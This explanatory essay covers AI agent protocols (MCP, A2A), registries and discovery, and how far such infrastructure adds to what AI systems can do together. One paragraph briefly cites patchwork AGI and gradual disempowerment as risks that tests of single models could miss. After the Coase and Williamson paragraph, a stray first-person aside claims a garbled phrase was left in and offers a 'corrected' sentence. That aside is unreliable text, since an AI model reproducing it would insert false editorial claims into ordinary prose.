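# Agent protocols, registries and payments: how much they add to the combined competence of AI systems

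## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

AI agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take many steps towards a goal instead of answering once. Since late 2024, AI companies have published open standards that let agents from different firms work with outside software and with each other. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent discover and call tools that others have published. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another, give it a task and receive the result. Registries (searchable lists of tools or agents), identity systems, payment systems and marketplaces have developed around these standards. Together, the standards and these systems form the connecting infrastructure of AI agents. It is an open question how much this infrastructure adds to what AI systems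 can do together, compared with the strength of the best models.

### One job, done two ways

One job junior bankers do is valuing a listed company from its public filings. It involves finding the right filings, pulling numbers out of long documents, estimating what the company's future cash is worth today, and writing up the answer.

One agent can attempt all of this. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a benchmark of 927 questions for financial analysts, gives every model the same six tools: a search of EDGAR (the US regulator's database of company filings), a web search, a page downloader, a lookup over the downloaded pages, a calculator and a share-price history. On one valuation question, Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns. It fetched market data and two filings, extracted the inputs, ran several batches of parallel calculations and submitted an answer that passed most of the checks. GPT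 5.4 Nano, a smaller model, took 34 turns, and its numbers were close but not accurate enough to earn credit. At the end of October 2026, the top model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4% overall and took about 16 minutes and $4.38 per question. No model scored above 35% on the financial modelling questions. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025), which used an earlier and easier set of questions, human experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question.

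A tool is a function that an agent can call to read data, compute something or change the world outside the model. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a typical one, an EDGAR search. The search takes a phrase and optional form types, company numbers and dates, and returns a list of filings with names, dates and links. The model only writes a structured request, and software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads at its next step.

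That software is the harness. It builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and ends the loop. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code, the company's coding product, as a harness and Claude as the model inside it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from) from the harness (the code that executes the loop), but also notes that people commonly call everything except the model a harness. The broader sense is enough for most purposes.

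*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that four agents produce together. Agent A coordinates the work, Agent B searches for news and filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then turns the results into a summary. The paper concludes that the group has a capability, financial analysis, that none of its members has.

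The four-agent example no longer illustrates well what a group adds, because a single agent with six tools now does much the same work, if imperfectly. It still shows where one system ends and another begins. In the Vals AI version, one harness holds every tool and everything the agent finds is kept in one place. In the four-agent version, B and C might run on different models and belong to different companies, so neither can see how the other works. They need a protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies that lets either side change its internals without breaking the connection.

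Such an agreement can keep the parts of a system connected without guaranteeing that a replacement part supplies the same information. In a small test reported in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), researchers took a commercial research agent whose EDGAR search ran on a paid third-party index and pointed the search at the regulator's own service instead. They kept the tool's name, description and parameters the same, so the agent needed no changes. But of the 40 queries for which both services returned something, only 21 produced identical sets of filings, so somebody still had to check the results.

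### Coordination cost

The four-agent version requires steps that the single agent avoids. Agent A has to find an agent that can parse filings, connect to it, describe the task, check the result and perhaps pay for it. Coordination cost is all the work and money needed to get separate systems to work together. Verification cost is the part of this spent on checking that delegated work is correct and permitted.

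Handoffs between agents can introduce errors. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, usually with a summary that loses some information. Suppose Agent C reports a revenue figure but leaves out the footnote saying that the company later restated it. Agent D will then compute a trend from the wrong figure, and nothing in D's own work will look wrong.

Researchers measure coordination overhead in different ways. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens, the units of text that models read and write, because every message between agents uses tokens that the same agents could have used for separate attempts at the problem. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) uses a broader measure, "contextual transaction cost", which is a weighted sum of six items: tokens and delay, handoffs, information lost in compression, drift in meaning,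 checking, and governance. A group of agents is worth having when its gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and mutual checking exceed this sum plus the extra computing and the governance risk.

Liu borrows the idea from the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who asked when one way of organising work becomes more costly than another. They focused on the costs of searching, bargaining and guarding against cheats, while Liu focuses mostly on the cost of moving context across a boundary without damaging it. That seems right to me for agents inside one company, but once agents from different companies start paying each other, the older costs presumably return. Liu offers the formula as a list of what to count, not as a universal production function, and the weights will differ from one setting to another.

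Shared protocols most directly address the work of finding and connecting. Checking is harder to standardise, and much depends on it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) hypothesises that total coordination cost can grow more slowly than the system's complexity, but only if tools connect through a shared standard and people can reuse tests across many combinations of agents.

I left a garbled phrase in the fourth sentence of the paragraph on Coase and Williamson. The sentence should read "That seems right for agents inside one company, but once agents from different companies start paying each other, the older costs presumably come back as well."

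### Aggregate competence

Aggregate competence is the range and difficulty of tasks that a whole population of connected AI systems can complete at a given cost and reliability. It differs from the score of the best single model, such as Gemini 4 Argon's 65.4%, which describes one model in one harness. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.6% on the same benchmark for $0.77 a question, less than a fifth of Gemini's cost. A network that sent easy questions to Muse Spark and hard ones to Gemini could answer more questions for the same money without any improvement in its best model.

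The number of agents running is also a poor guide to their combined competence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted tasks in posts on Moltbook, a social network with over two million AI agents, and watched the replies. The tasks ranged from simple counting to very hard exam questions. Together, the agents did worse on the hard questions than individual frontier models (the most capable models of the time), and most posts drew no reply. When agents did engage, they could often combine the information correctly. Agents on Moltbook don't have to answer, and no task or payment binds them together, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on numbers alone than against organised networks.

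Li and colleagues count a group as collectively intelligent if it beats its best member working alone. A group usually uses far more tokens than one agent, so He and colleagues apply a stricter test, comparing the group with independent agents given the same token budget. In the strictest version, they count the independent agents as correct if any one of them is. Groups whose members held different facts and shared them beat even this standard, by about a third with a 27-billion-parameter model. When every agent had the same information, existing methods failed to beat a majority vote.

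### The claim, and a simple way to write it

Tomašev and colleagues call MCP and A2A "connective infrastructure" and write that the spread of such standards "may be as significant a driver towards emergent general capability" as progress in the skills of individual agents. The claim is part of their case for patchwork AGI, general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They argue that the two may matter about equally, which is a weaker claim than that infrastructure matters more than models, and they don't support it with measurements.

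The answer matters because some accounts of slow AI catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, depend on a capable network of AI systems but don't require any single system to be superhuman. Tests of individual models could miss such a network, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI.

Write aggregate competence as C = f(M, I), where M is model capability and I is infrastructure. The two are complements if better infrastructure raises the gain from better models, and substitutes if better models make infrastructure matter less. (In calculus terms, ∂²C/∂M∂I is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.)

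Calling infrastructure a "multiplier" assumes that competence is the product of model quality and infrastructure quality, or C = M × I. If both are measured from 0 to 1, raising I from 0.2 to 0.6 increases competence by 0.20 for a middling model (M = 0.5) and by 0.36 for a strong one (M = 0.9). But if either a good model or good infrastructure is enough to get a task done, then C = 1 − (1 − M)(1 − I), and the same improvement still adds 0.20 for the middling model but only 0.04 for the strong one. A model that can write its own connector to any database would bring us closer to this second case.

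Benchmarks can mislead about whether infrastructure substitutes for model capability or complements it. When scores are capped at 100%, a strong model has little room to improve on easy tasks, so infrastructure may look like a substitute on those tasks and a complement on hard ones.

### What "depends more on" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings: which factor explains more of today's differences between systems, which would add more competence if improved now, and which would reduce competence more if removed. One function can give a different answer to each reading. Take C = M × I again, with M = 0.9 and I = 0.3. If every system uses the same infrastructure, models explain all the differences between systems. Raising I by 0.1 adds 0.09 to competence, while raising M by 0.1 adds only 0.03, and removing either one reduces competence to zero.

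Most evidence on today's differences comes from harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the harness for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, which makes the effects of model and harness hard to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses were properly crossed, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though the interval for the model's share was wide, from 54% to 93%.

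*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, suggests the opposite. Changing the harness around one fixed model added 11.0 points out of 100, while changing the model inside a fixed harness changed the score by 5.1 to 6.0 points. Both findings can be right, because a factor's share depends on how widely it varies in the sample. Bulut's leaderboard spans almost three years of submissions, whereas *DeltaScience* compared a few models and two harnesses.

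The harness's share also depends on how a study counts the interaction between model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) includes it in that share, while Bulut reports it separately. None of these figures measures registries, payments or links between companies, so they apply to connecting infrastructure only by analogy.

To ask which factor would add more if improved now, we need a common unit, such as a dollar or a year of work, because improving M by a tenth may not take the same effort as improving I by a tenth. Tomašev and colleagues' word "driver" fits this reading of the question best. Before-and-after scores rarely show which factor would add more. The top score rose from 46.8% to 65.4% between the 2025 finance benchmark and its successor, but the models improved, the harness gained two tools and the questions got harder at the same time.

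*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts of a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the model's context, and controls that don't depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without the tool interface, the model cannot act on anything outside its own text. The model is just as necessary as the harness, so removing either one entirely would make it look all-important and could not show which matters more.

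The question is more useful if it accounts for what people would use instead if a protocol or model disappeared. Without MCP, developers could still write separate connectors, so the loss would be their extra work plus the connections that nobody would find worth building. Models can be replaced too. If the ten best models on the Vals AI leaderboard were removed, the eleventh would still score 58.6%.

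## How an agent reaches tools: the Model Context Protocol

Suppose 10 applications running AI agents all need the same 100 tools. Without a standard, somebody has to write a connector for every pair, or 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. If every application and tool implements one shared protocol, 10 + 100 = 110 implementations are enough. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) makes the same comparison with three of each, where nine connectors fall to six. The gap widens with each new application or tool. An eleventh application would need 100 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more implementation with it.

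This arithmetic slightly overstates the savings, because nobody would build all 1,000 connectors. The standard saves work only if people would otherwise have written more than 110 of them, or 11% of the pairs, and only if implementing the protocol takes no more effort than writing one connector. The larger benefit may be the connections that nobody would have written without it. A small research group is unlikely to get its database built into ten commercial products, but it can publish one MCP server.

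A shared message format would help much less if developers still had to train a model for each new tool. In early dialogue systems, adding a service such as restaurant booking usually meant collecting new training data. Schlapbach traces the solution to Schema-Guided Dialogue, a 2019 Google project in which a single model handled services it had never seen by reading plain-language descriptions of them. MCP depends on the same ability, so even the simplest use of the protocol requires a fairly capable model.

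### One exchange, step by step

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. It contains the harness and decides which connections to allow. For each connection it runs a client, which is code that exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on the same computer or on another company's machines. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. In the finance example, the EDGAR search could be one server and the share-price history another, and neither would see what the agent asked the other.

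Until July 2026, every connection began with an initialisation handshake. The client sent its protocol version and the features it supported, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. The current version drops this step. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's features, and a client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance.

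The client then asks which tools the server has. MCP messages use JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Here is a simplified request, followed by the reply that an EDGAR server might give:

```json
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

```json
{"id": 1, "result": {"tools": [{
  "name": "search_filings",
  "description": "Find company filings containing a phrase",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
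    "properties": {
      "phrase": {"type": "string"},
      "form_type": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["phrase"]
  }
}]}}
```

The `inputSchema`, or tool schema, lists the arguments the tool accepts, their types and which of them it requires. The harness puts the tool's name, description and schema into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything.

Next, the model decides whether any of the listed tools would help. If one would, the model writes a short piece of JSON with the tool's name and arguments, the usual mechanism that Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, describe. The client sends this to the server as a call, and the server runs the search and replies:

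```json
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  "name": "search_filings",
  "arguments": {"phrase": "restated revenue", "form_type": "10-K"}
}}
```

```json
{"id": 2, "result": {
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "3 filings found: ..."}],
  "isError": false
}}
```

Once the harness has added the result to the context, the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failed call. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. If the request is well formed but the tool can't carry it out, perhaps because a departure date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The model can then correct the date and try again. A server can also respond to a call by requesting user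 input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

### What the standard fixes and what it leaves to the model

MCP specifies the message format, how a client learns what a server offers, and how a remote server checks that a caller has permission. The permission check builds on OAuth, a web standard in which a user approves access and the application receives a token that lets it act within set limits.

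Even with a standard, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, according to the protocol's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so some of those 110 implementations take substantial work. The design also assumes that a person will approve access in a browser. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists this as a gap to close, because callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud while their user is away.

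The model chooses which tool to call. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it gives no method for choosing the right tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the most common failures are wrong tools and wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

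A schema only partly specifies how to fill in a tool's arguments. If it defines a due date as text, the model still has to guess between "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". When Anthropic's engineers added sample calls to the tool definitions, accuracy on complex arguments rose from 72% to 90% in an internal test. This suggests that some apparent model failures are caused by poorly written tool descriptions.

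The protocol helps least with results that are wrong but well formed. A server can publish a schema for its output, and the client can check each result against it, but this checks only the form. A search that misses the only relevant filing still returns a valid list with `isError` set to false. The replacement EDGAR search, which often returned different filings from the original, could pass every such check.

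### The cost of describing tools

Tool descriptions take up space in the model's context. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the tool catalogue with every request, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out. Since July 2026, servers have had to state how long their tool list stays valid. This saves the client from asking the server again, but the model still has the whole list in its context.

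*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives a simple formula for the total. If a conversation has K turns and the description of tool i takes τᵢ tokens, the cost is

T = K × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N).

With 120 tools at 395 tokens each, the descriptions take 47,400 tokens per turn, or about 1.42 million over 30 turns. The figure of 395 tokens is a rule of thumb, so this is only an estimate of what a large company might face.

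The number of tokens that tool descriptions use varies widely between catalogues. In Anthropic's example, five servers with 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation started. Slack's 11 tools used 21,000 of those tokens, nearly as many as GitHub's 35 tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that PayPal's catalogue used 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user's first message. That catalogue holds more than 2,000 tools, so its descriptions average roughly 70 tokens each, against about 950 in Anthropic's example. The token count seems to depend at least as much on how people write the descriptions as on the protocol.

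AI providers reduce the cost with prompt caching, storing the processed form of text that hasn't changed and charging less to reuse it. Caching doesn't free any space in the context, though, and as Saha and colleagues note, the model still has to pick one tool out of the whole catalogue.

### Loading descriptions on demand

One remedy is to show the model a tool's description only when the model needs that tool. Claude Code has 43 built-in tools but initially loads only a core set and a search tool for finding the rest. The April edition of *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, described this approach as unique to Claude Code, but by July the study described it as a spreading pattern. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) goes further, starting with no external tool descriptions. It searches for tools by keyword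 and can request names only, short descriptions or full schemas, so it uses few tokens on tools it considers but doesn't call.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, an agent used about 77,000 tokens of context before starting any work, and searching for tools on demand cut this to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy also rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the stronger Opus 4.5.

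Those two results don't settle whether better infrastructure and better models are complements or substitutes. Tool search eliminated a similar share of each model's errors, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Counted in points, the stronger model gained only about a third as much (8.6 against 25), which suggests that tool search is a substitute for model strength, but Opus 4.5 also had far fewer errors left to remove. Both models date from 2025, and the two data points come from a vendor's own test.

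PayPal put its search in a server between the agents and all the company's tools, so the agents' own software needed no changes. The model has access to only two tools, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. It describes the tool it needs in ordinary language and gets back the five most relevant ones. One search matches keywords and another matches meaning. Each supplies 15 candidates, and the system merges the two rankings. Searching by meaning helps when the user and the catalogue use different words. For example, PayPal doesn't have a Slack server, so a request to send a Slack message returned the Microsoft Teams tool.

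The tool descriptions loaded at the start fell from 140,200 tokens to 1,300, although each search then adds about 2,500 tokens of schemas. In a test of 45 queries that had a suitable tool, the search placed the right one in the top five 43 times and first 38 times. For a request to schedule a meeting, for example, it wrongly ranked the tool for responding to invitations above the one for creating events. Half of the searches took more than 440 milliseconds and one in twenty took more than 936, whereas the team had aimed for 95% to finish within 500. Saha and colleagues tested whether the search finds the right tool, but did not compare how many tasks agents complete with and without it.

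*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that on-demand loading removes MCP's main cost disadvantage, citing 85- to 160-fold reductions in token use. The evidence comes largely from vendors and varies more than that range suggests. One product in the paper's comparison cut tokens by 71% to 97%, a factor of 3 to 33. On-demand loading almost certainly saves tokens, but how many depends on how bloated the tool catalogue was to begin with.

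### Calling tools from code

Loading fewer tool descriptions doesn't reduce the size of the results that tools return. If a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record, the transcript passes through the model twice, once when the agent reads it and again when it writes the call to Salesforce. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also make mistakes when copying the transcript.

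Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. For example, to find which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget, an agent using ordinary calls fetches each person's expenses separately and ends up with more than 2,000 expense items in its context. A program can instead fetch the records, add them up and compare the totals with the budgets, so that the model reads only the two or three names that come out.

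The largest saving Anthropic reports for this approach, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from a worked example. The measured gains are smaller and, though useful, far from transformative. On complex research tasks, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a second benchmark.

Running model-written code also requires a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage), resource limits and monitoring. The approach works only if the model writes correct code, so it should reduce coordination overhead more as models improve.

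### Versions and governance

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed MCP at Anthropic in 2024. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release of the specification (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). The table draws on the timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

| Version | Main additions or changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First public release |
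| March 2025 | Remote servers and authorisation |
| June 2025 | Structured results; servers can ask the user for information |
| November 2025 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| July 2026 | No handshake or sessions; formal system of extensions |

The biggest change since November 2025 is that MCP is now stateless, meaning a server no longer has to keep session data between requests. Previously, a company running many copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or store that data where every copy could reach it. Now any copy can handle any request, which makes large services cheaper and simpler to run.

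Some tools still need to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to include it in each later call. The model therefore does a little bookkeeping that the infrastructure used to do. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

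The official changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists many smaller changes. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, which makes prompt caching more effective. The maintainers moved support for long-running tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension. They also deprecated several features, including one that let a server request text from the host's model, and promised to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months.

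Some of these changes break existing software, particularly where developers relied on sessions. Each of the 110 implementations may need work when the standard changes, and the count doesn't include that upkeep. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a fixed schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later release instead of delaying the whole specification.

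In December 2025, MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes and PyTorch. A neutral host matters because companies may hesitate to build on a standard that a competitor could change at will. The protocol's day-to-day management seems to have changed less. Soria Parra is still a lead maintainer, and a group of core maintainers helps decide which proposals enter each release, while working groups sort the proposals in their own areas.

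### The case for doing without it

Some developers think that a capable model with a command line needs no such protocol. A command line lets an agent run programs by typing text commands, and most programs include instructions that the agent can display the same way. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reports that he stopped using MCP with coding agents altogether because command-line programs and code libraries do the same job more effectively. Mini-SWE-agent, one of the coding agents in *Harness Engineering*, has a single tool for running shell commands. Its developers kept it minimal to see how far a model's ability can replace the software around it.

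Part of the argument is that models have read decades of manuals, tutorials and forum answers about the command line, while tool schemas are recent and enter mainly in the later stages of training. The other part is that MCP uses more tokens. In one widely shared benchmark, MCP servers used 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line tools, though the benchmark report attributes this to large catalogues and many calls, which on-demand loading and calling tools from code can reduce.

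The sceptics' case seems strongest for a coding agent on a developer's own machine, where the programs are already installed and the developer's permissions already apply. It is weaker at a company like PayPal, which routes every tool call through one gateway to check permissions and keep records, and shows each user only the tools they may call. If the sceptics are right even there, better models would replace this part of the connecting infrastructure. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compares the two approaches in a controlled test on one software task, with seven harnesses and five models.

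## How agents find each other and hand over work

When an agent calls the EDGAR search from the finance example, it sends a phrase and gets back a list of filings. Suppose Agent A instead asks Agent C, which belongs to another company, for five years of revenue adjusted for restatements. C decides which filings to open. It may take hours or ask A a question, and A never sees how C reached its figures.

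A2A standardises this second kind of exchange. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (A2A Protocol) treats the other agent as opaque, so two agents can work together without access to each other's memory, plans or tools. The client gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). This lets a company sell its agent's work without revealing how the agent does it, but A can look for C's mistakes only in the result.

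According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), developers previously had to write custom code for every new pairing of agents built on different frameworks. With A2A, as with MCP, each side implements the shared protocol once.

MCP could also do part of the job. Its servers can request information from the user and, with an optional extension, run long tasks, so a developer could wrap Agent C as an MCP tool. Many developers would probably do that if A2A disappeared, though they would have to invent their own way to follow a task and talk to C during it. Comparing A2A with no standard at all therefore overstates how much work it saves them.

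### One task from start to finish

C's owner first publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent, at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its own domain. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Filings Extractor",
  "description": "Extracts figures from company filings",
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "skills": [{
    "id": "extract-revenue",
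    "name": "Revenue extraction",
    "description": "Annual revenue, adjusted for restatements",
    "tags": ["finance", "filings"]
  }]
}
```

The full card also lists C's addresses and the message formats it accepts, in order of preference, and says how callers must prove who they are. A obtains a credential, such as an OAuth token, outside the protocol and attaches it to every request, and C must check it each time.

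A then sends a message containing one or more parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data. C can reply directly to a simple request, but otherwise it creates a task with its own ID. By default, A's request stays open until the task ends or C needs something. Ghumare notes that this works for a five-second answer but can cause a timeout on a twenty-minute research job, so for long jobs A should ask C to return the task ID immediately.

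A task normally starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause because C needs more input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A has three ways to follow it:

- **Polling:** A asks for the current state every so often. This works almost anywhere but wastes requests.
- **Streaming:** C sends updates over an open connection as they happen.
- **Push notifications:** C sends updates to a web address that A has registered, so A doesn't have to keep a connection open. A has to be able to handle duplicates.

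Suppose C finds that the company changed its financial year. It can pause the task and ask what to do:

```json
{"task": {
  "id": "task-7",
  "contextId": "valuation-1",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {"parts": [{
      "text": "The financial year changed in 2023. Use calendar years?"
    }]}
  }
}}
```

A answers with a new message that carries the same task ID, and C resumes work. When C finishes, it returns an artifact, the protocol's name for a task's output. Here the artifact could be a table of revenue figures as structured data, perhaps with a PDF. The A2A Protocol specification separates artifacts from messages because messages aren't a reliable way to deliver results. A may miss some messages while disconnected, and C decides which ones to keep.

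A finished task can't be reopened. If A finds a mistake, it has to start a new task, which can share the old one's `contextId` to link the two. A can also ask C to cancel a task that is still running, though C may not be able to.

C alone decides when the task counts as completed. The protocol has no state in which A accepts or disputes the work, and no required field for evidence that the answer is right. A can ask for page references in its opening message, but C doesn't have to provide them. A2A therefore makes it easier to instruct another agent and follow its progress, but most of the work of checking the answer remains.

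### What version 1.0 changed

Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, and by April more than 150 organisations supported the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). On 17 August, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body that already hosted MCP, though the two standards remain separate projects.

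In version 0.3, an Agent Card gave one main address for the agent. In version 1.0, it gives an ordered list of addresses, and the same agent can offer up to three standard message formats, which must all behave alike. Version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks. The second part of the builder's guide, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, points out that a client that lost its task IDs previously lost the work. Two of the protocol's maintainers, speaking at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026), also listed signed Agent Cards, newer OAuth flows and support for several customers on one service among the changes.

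Sources differ on whether 1.0 introduced the state in which an agent pauses for authorisation. The builder's guide lists it as an addition, but A2A Protocol documentation from 2025 already describes an `auth-required` state. The 1.0 specification does set out in detail what each side should do when a task enters that state.

Version 1.0 renamed the task states and changed how messages mark their contents, so a program written for 0.3 can't read 1.0 messages without an update. An agent can advertise both versions on its card, and the official Python library supports both. The JavaScript library didn't reach 1.0 until 22 July, more than four months after the specification was final. Companies whose agents use different programming languages may have to run two versions for a while, and MCP's changes require the same kind of upkeep.

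### How an agent learns that another exists

So far, A has known where to find C. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen ways for one agent to find another. The survey is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

The simplest method is a fixed address. If A knows the domain name of C's owner, it can fetch C's Agent Card from the standard path on that domain. This suits a travel agent that wants to book with a particular hotel chain, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a translator and knows of none.

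A curated catalogue, such as a company's list of approved agents for its staff, solves that problem for a limited set of agents. The A2A Registry is a public curated catalogue, but when Jimenez and colleagues surveyed it in July 2026, software had no way to search it, so people had to browse it by hand. A2A lets clients use registries but doesn't define a standard way to query them.

The MCP Registry is more open. Anyone can list a publicly available MCP server there after using GitHub, the domain name system or a file on their website to prove that they control the name they publish under. The registry is a single central service. It covers only MCP servers, so an agent looking for other agents has to look elsewhere.

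Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a draft standard meant to connect such separate lists. A domain publishes a single catalogue of everything it offers, including MCP servers and A2A agents. Registries can collect these catalogues and answer searches across them. According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, each catalogue should help an agent work out where the right capability is, which one to use and whether it is safe to connect.

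AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, runs a decentralised directory called the Agent Directory Service. It uses a distributed hash table, an index divided among many computers, instead of a central list. An agent's owner describes it using a shared list of more than 100 skills, such as those in computer vision or security. A searcher sends a skill to the index, gets back the identifiers of matching records and the addresses of the servers that hold them, and fetches the records. Jimenez and colleagues consider the service the most complete federated directory in their survey, but it doesn't directly index A2A's Agent Cards, and other systems haven't adopted its format. AGNTCY (2026) presents the directory as a lower layer on which ARD and other registries could run, which might reduce that problem.

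The methods also differ in how they deal with descriptions that are false or out of date.

| Method | False descriptions | Stale descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed address (A2A) | An optional signature shows who published the card and that nobody altered it | Cached copies can expire, but earlier visitors get no notice of changes |
| Curated catalogue (A2A Registry) | Curators choose what to list | Regular checks show whether an agent is still available |
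| Open registry (MCP Registry) | Publishers must prove that they control the name | The survey describes no expiry or regular checks |
| Search across registries (ARD) | Catalogues include information for verifying each entry | Publishers can update one file, though a registry's copy may lag |
| Decentralised directory (AGNTCY) | Content-based identifiers reveal altered records, and the design includes signing | The service can detect running agents in some environments, but an old record may outlive its agent |

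Most of these checks establish who wrote a description or whether someone has changed it, not whether it is true. C's card could carry a valid signature even if C never makes the promised adjustment for restatements. Ghumare advises developers that the examples in a card's skills section are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read them when choosing which agent to hire. Curators could test an agent before listing it, but they would have to do this work for each agent and repeat it after each update.

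Stale registrations are easier to fix. Two of the surveyed proposals delete a registration unless the agent renews it before a deadline, which removes agents that disappear without notice. This helps less when an agent keeps renewing an old description after its owner has replaced the underlying model. Jimenez designed one of the two proposals, which may colour the survey's view of the approach.

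Finding an agent by what it can do is still harder than finding one by name. Jimenez and colleagues found no standard for searching by capability, and the systems that offer it describe agents in incompatible ways. PayPal's tool search suggests that matching a request to a description is feasible within one company. But publishers on the open internet have a reason to exaggerate their descriptions, and the PayPal test is little evidence of how well search would work when they do.

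### What the protocols cannot express

A2A helps one agent give work to another. It has much less to offer if, say, five agents have to decide together whether a new system meets a company's compliance rules. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, list six things that such a group would need:

- rules for admitting and removing members
- structured debate
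- voting
- a record of minority views
- a way to refer decisions to a human
- a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision

Each protocol gets two points for full support of an item and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12. MCP and A2A each score 1. The highest score is 2, shared by IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations.

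The current A2A specification confirms most of this. Agents can send each other arguments or votes as ordinary text, but the protocol gives the recipient no standard way to count the votes or preserve a dissenting view. A2A scores its one point for Agent Cards, which Kang and Diponegoro count as a partial form of membership because they make agents known but do not admit them to any group.

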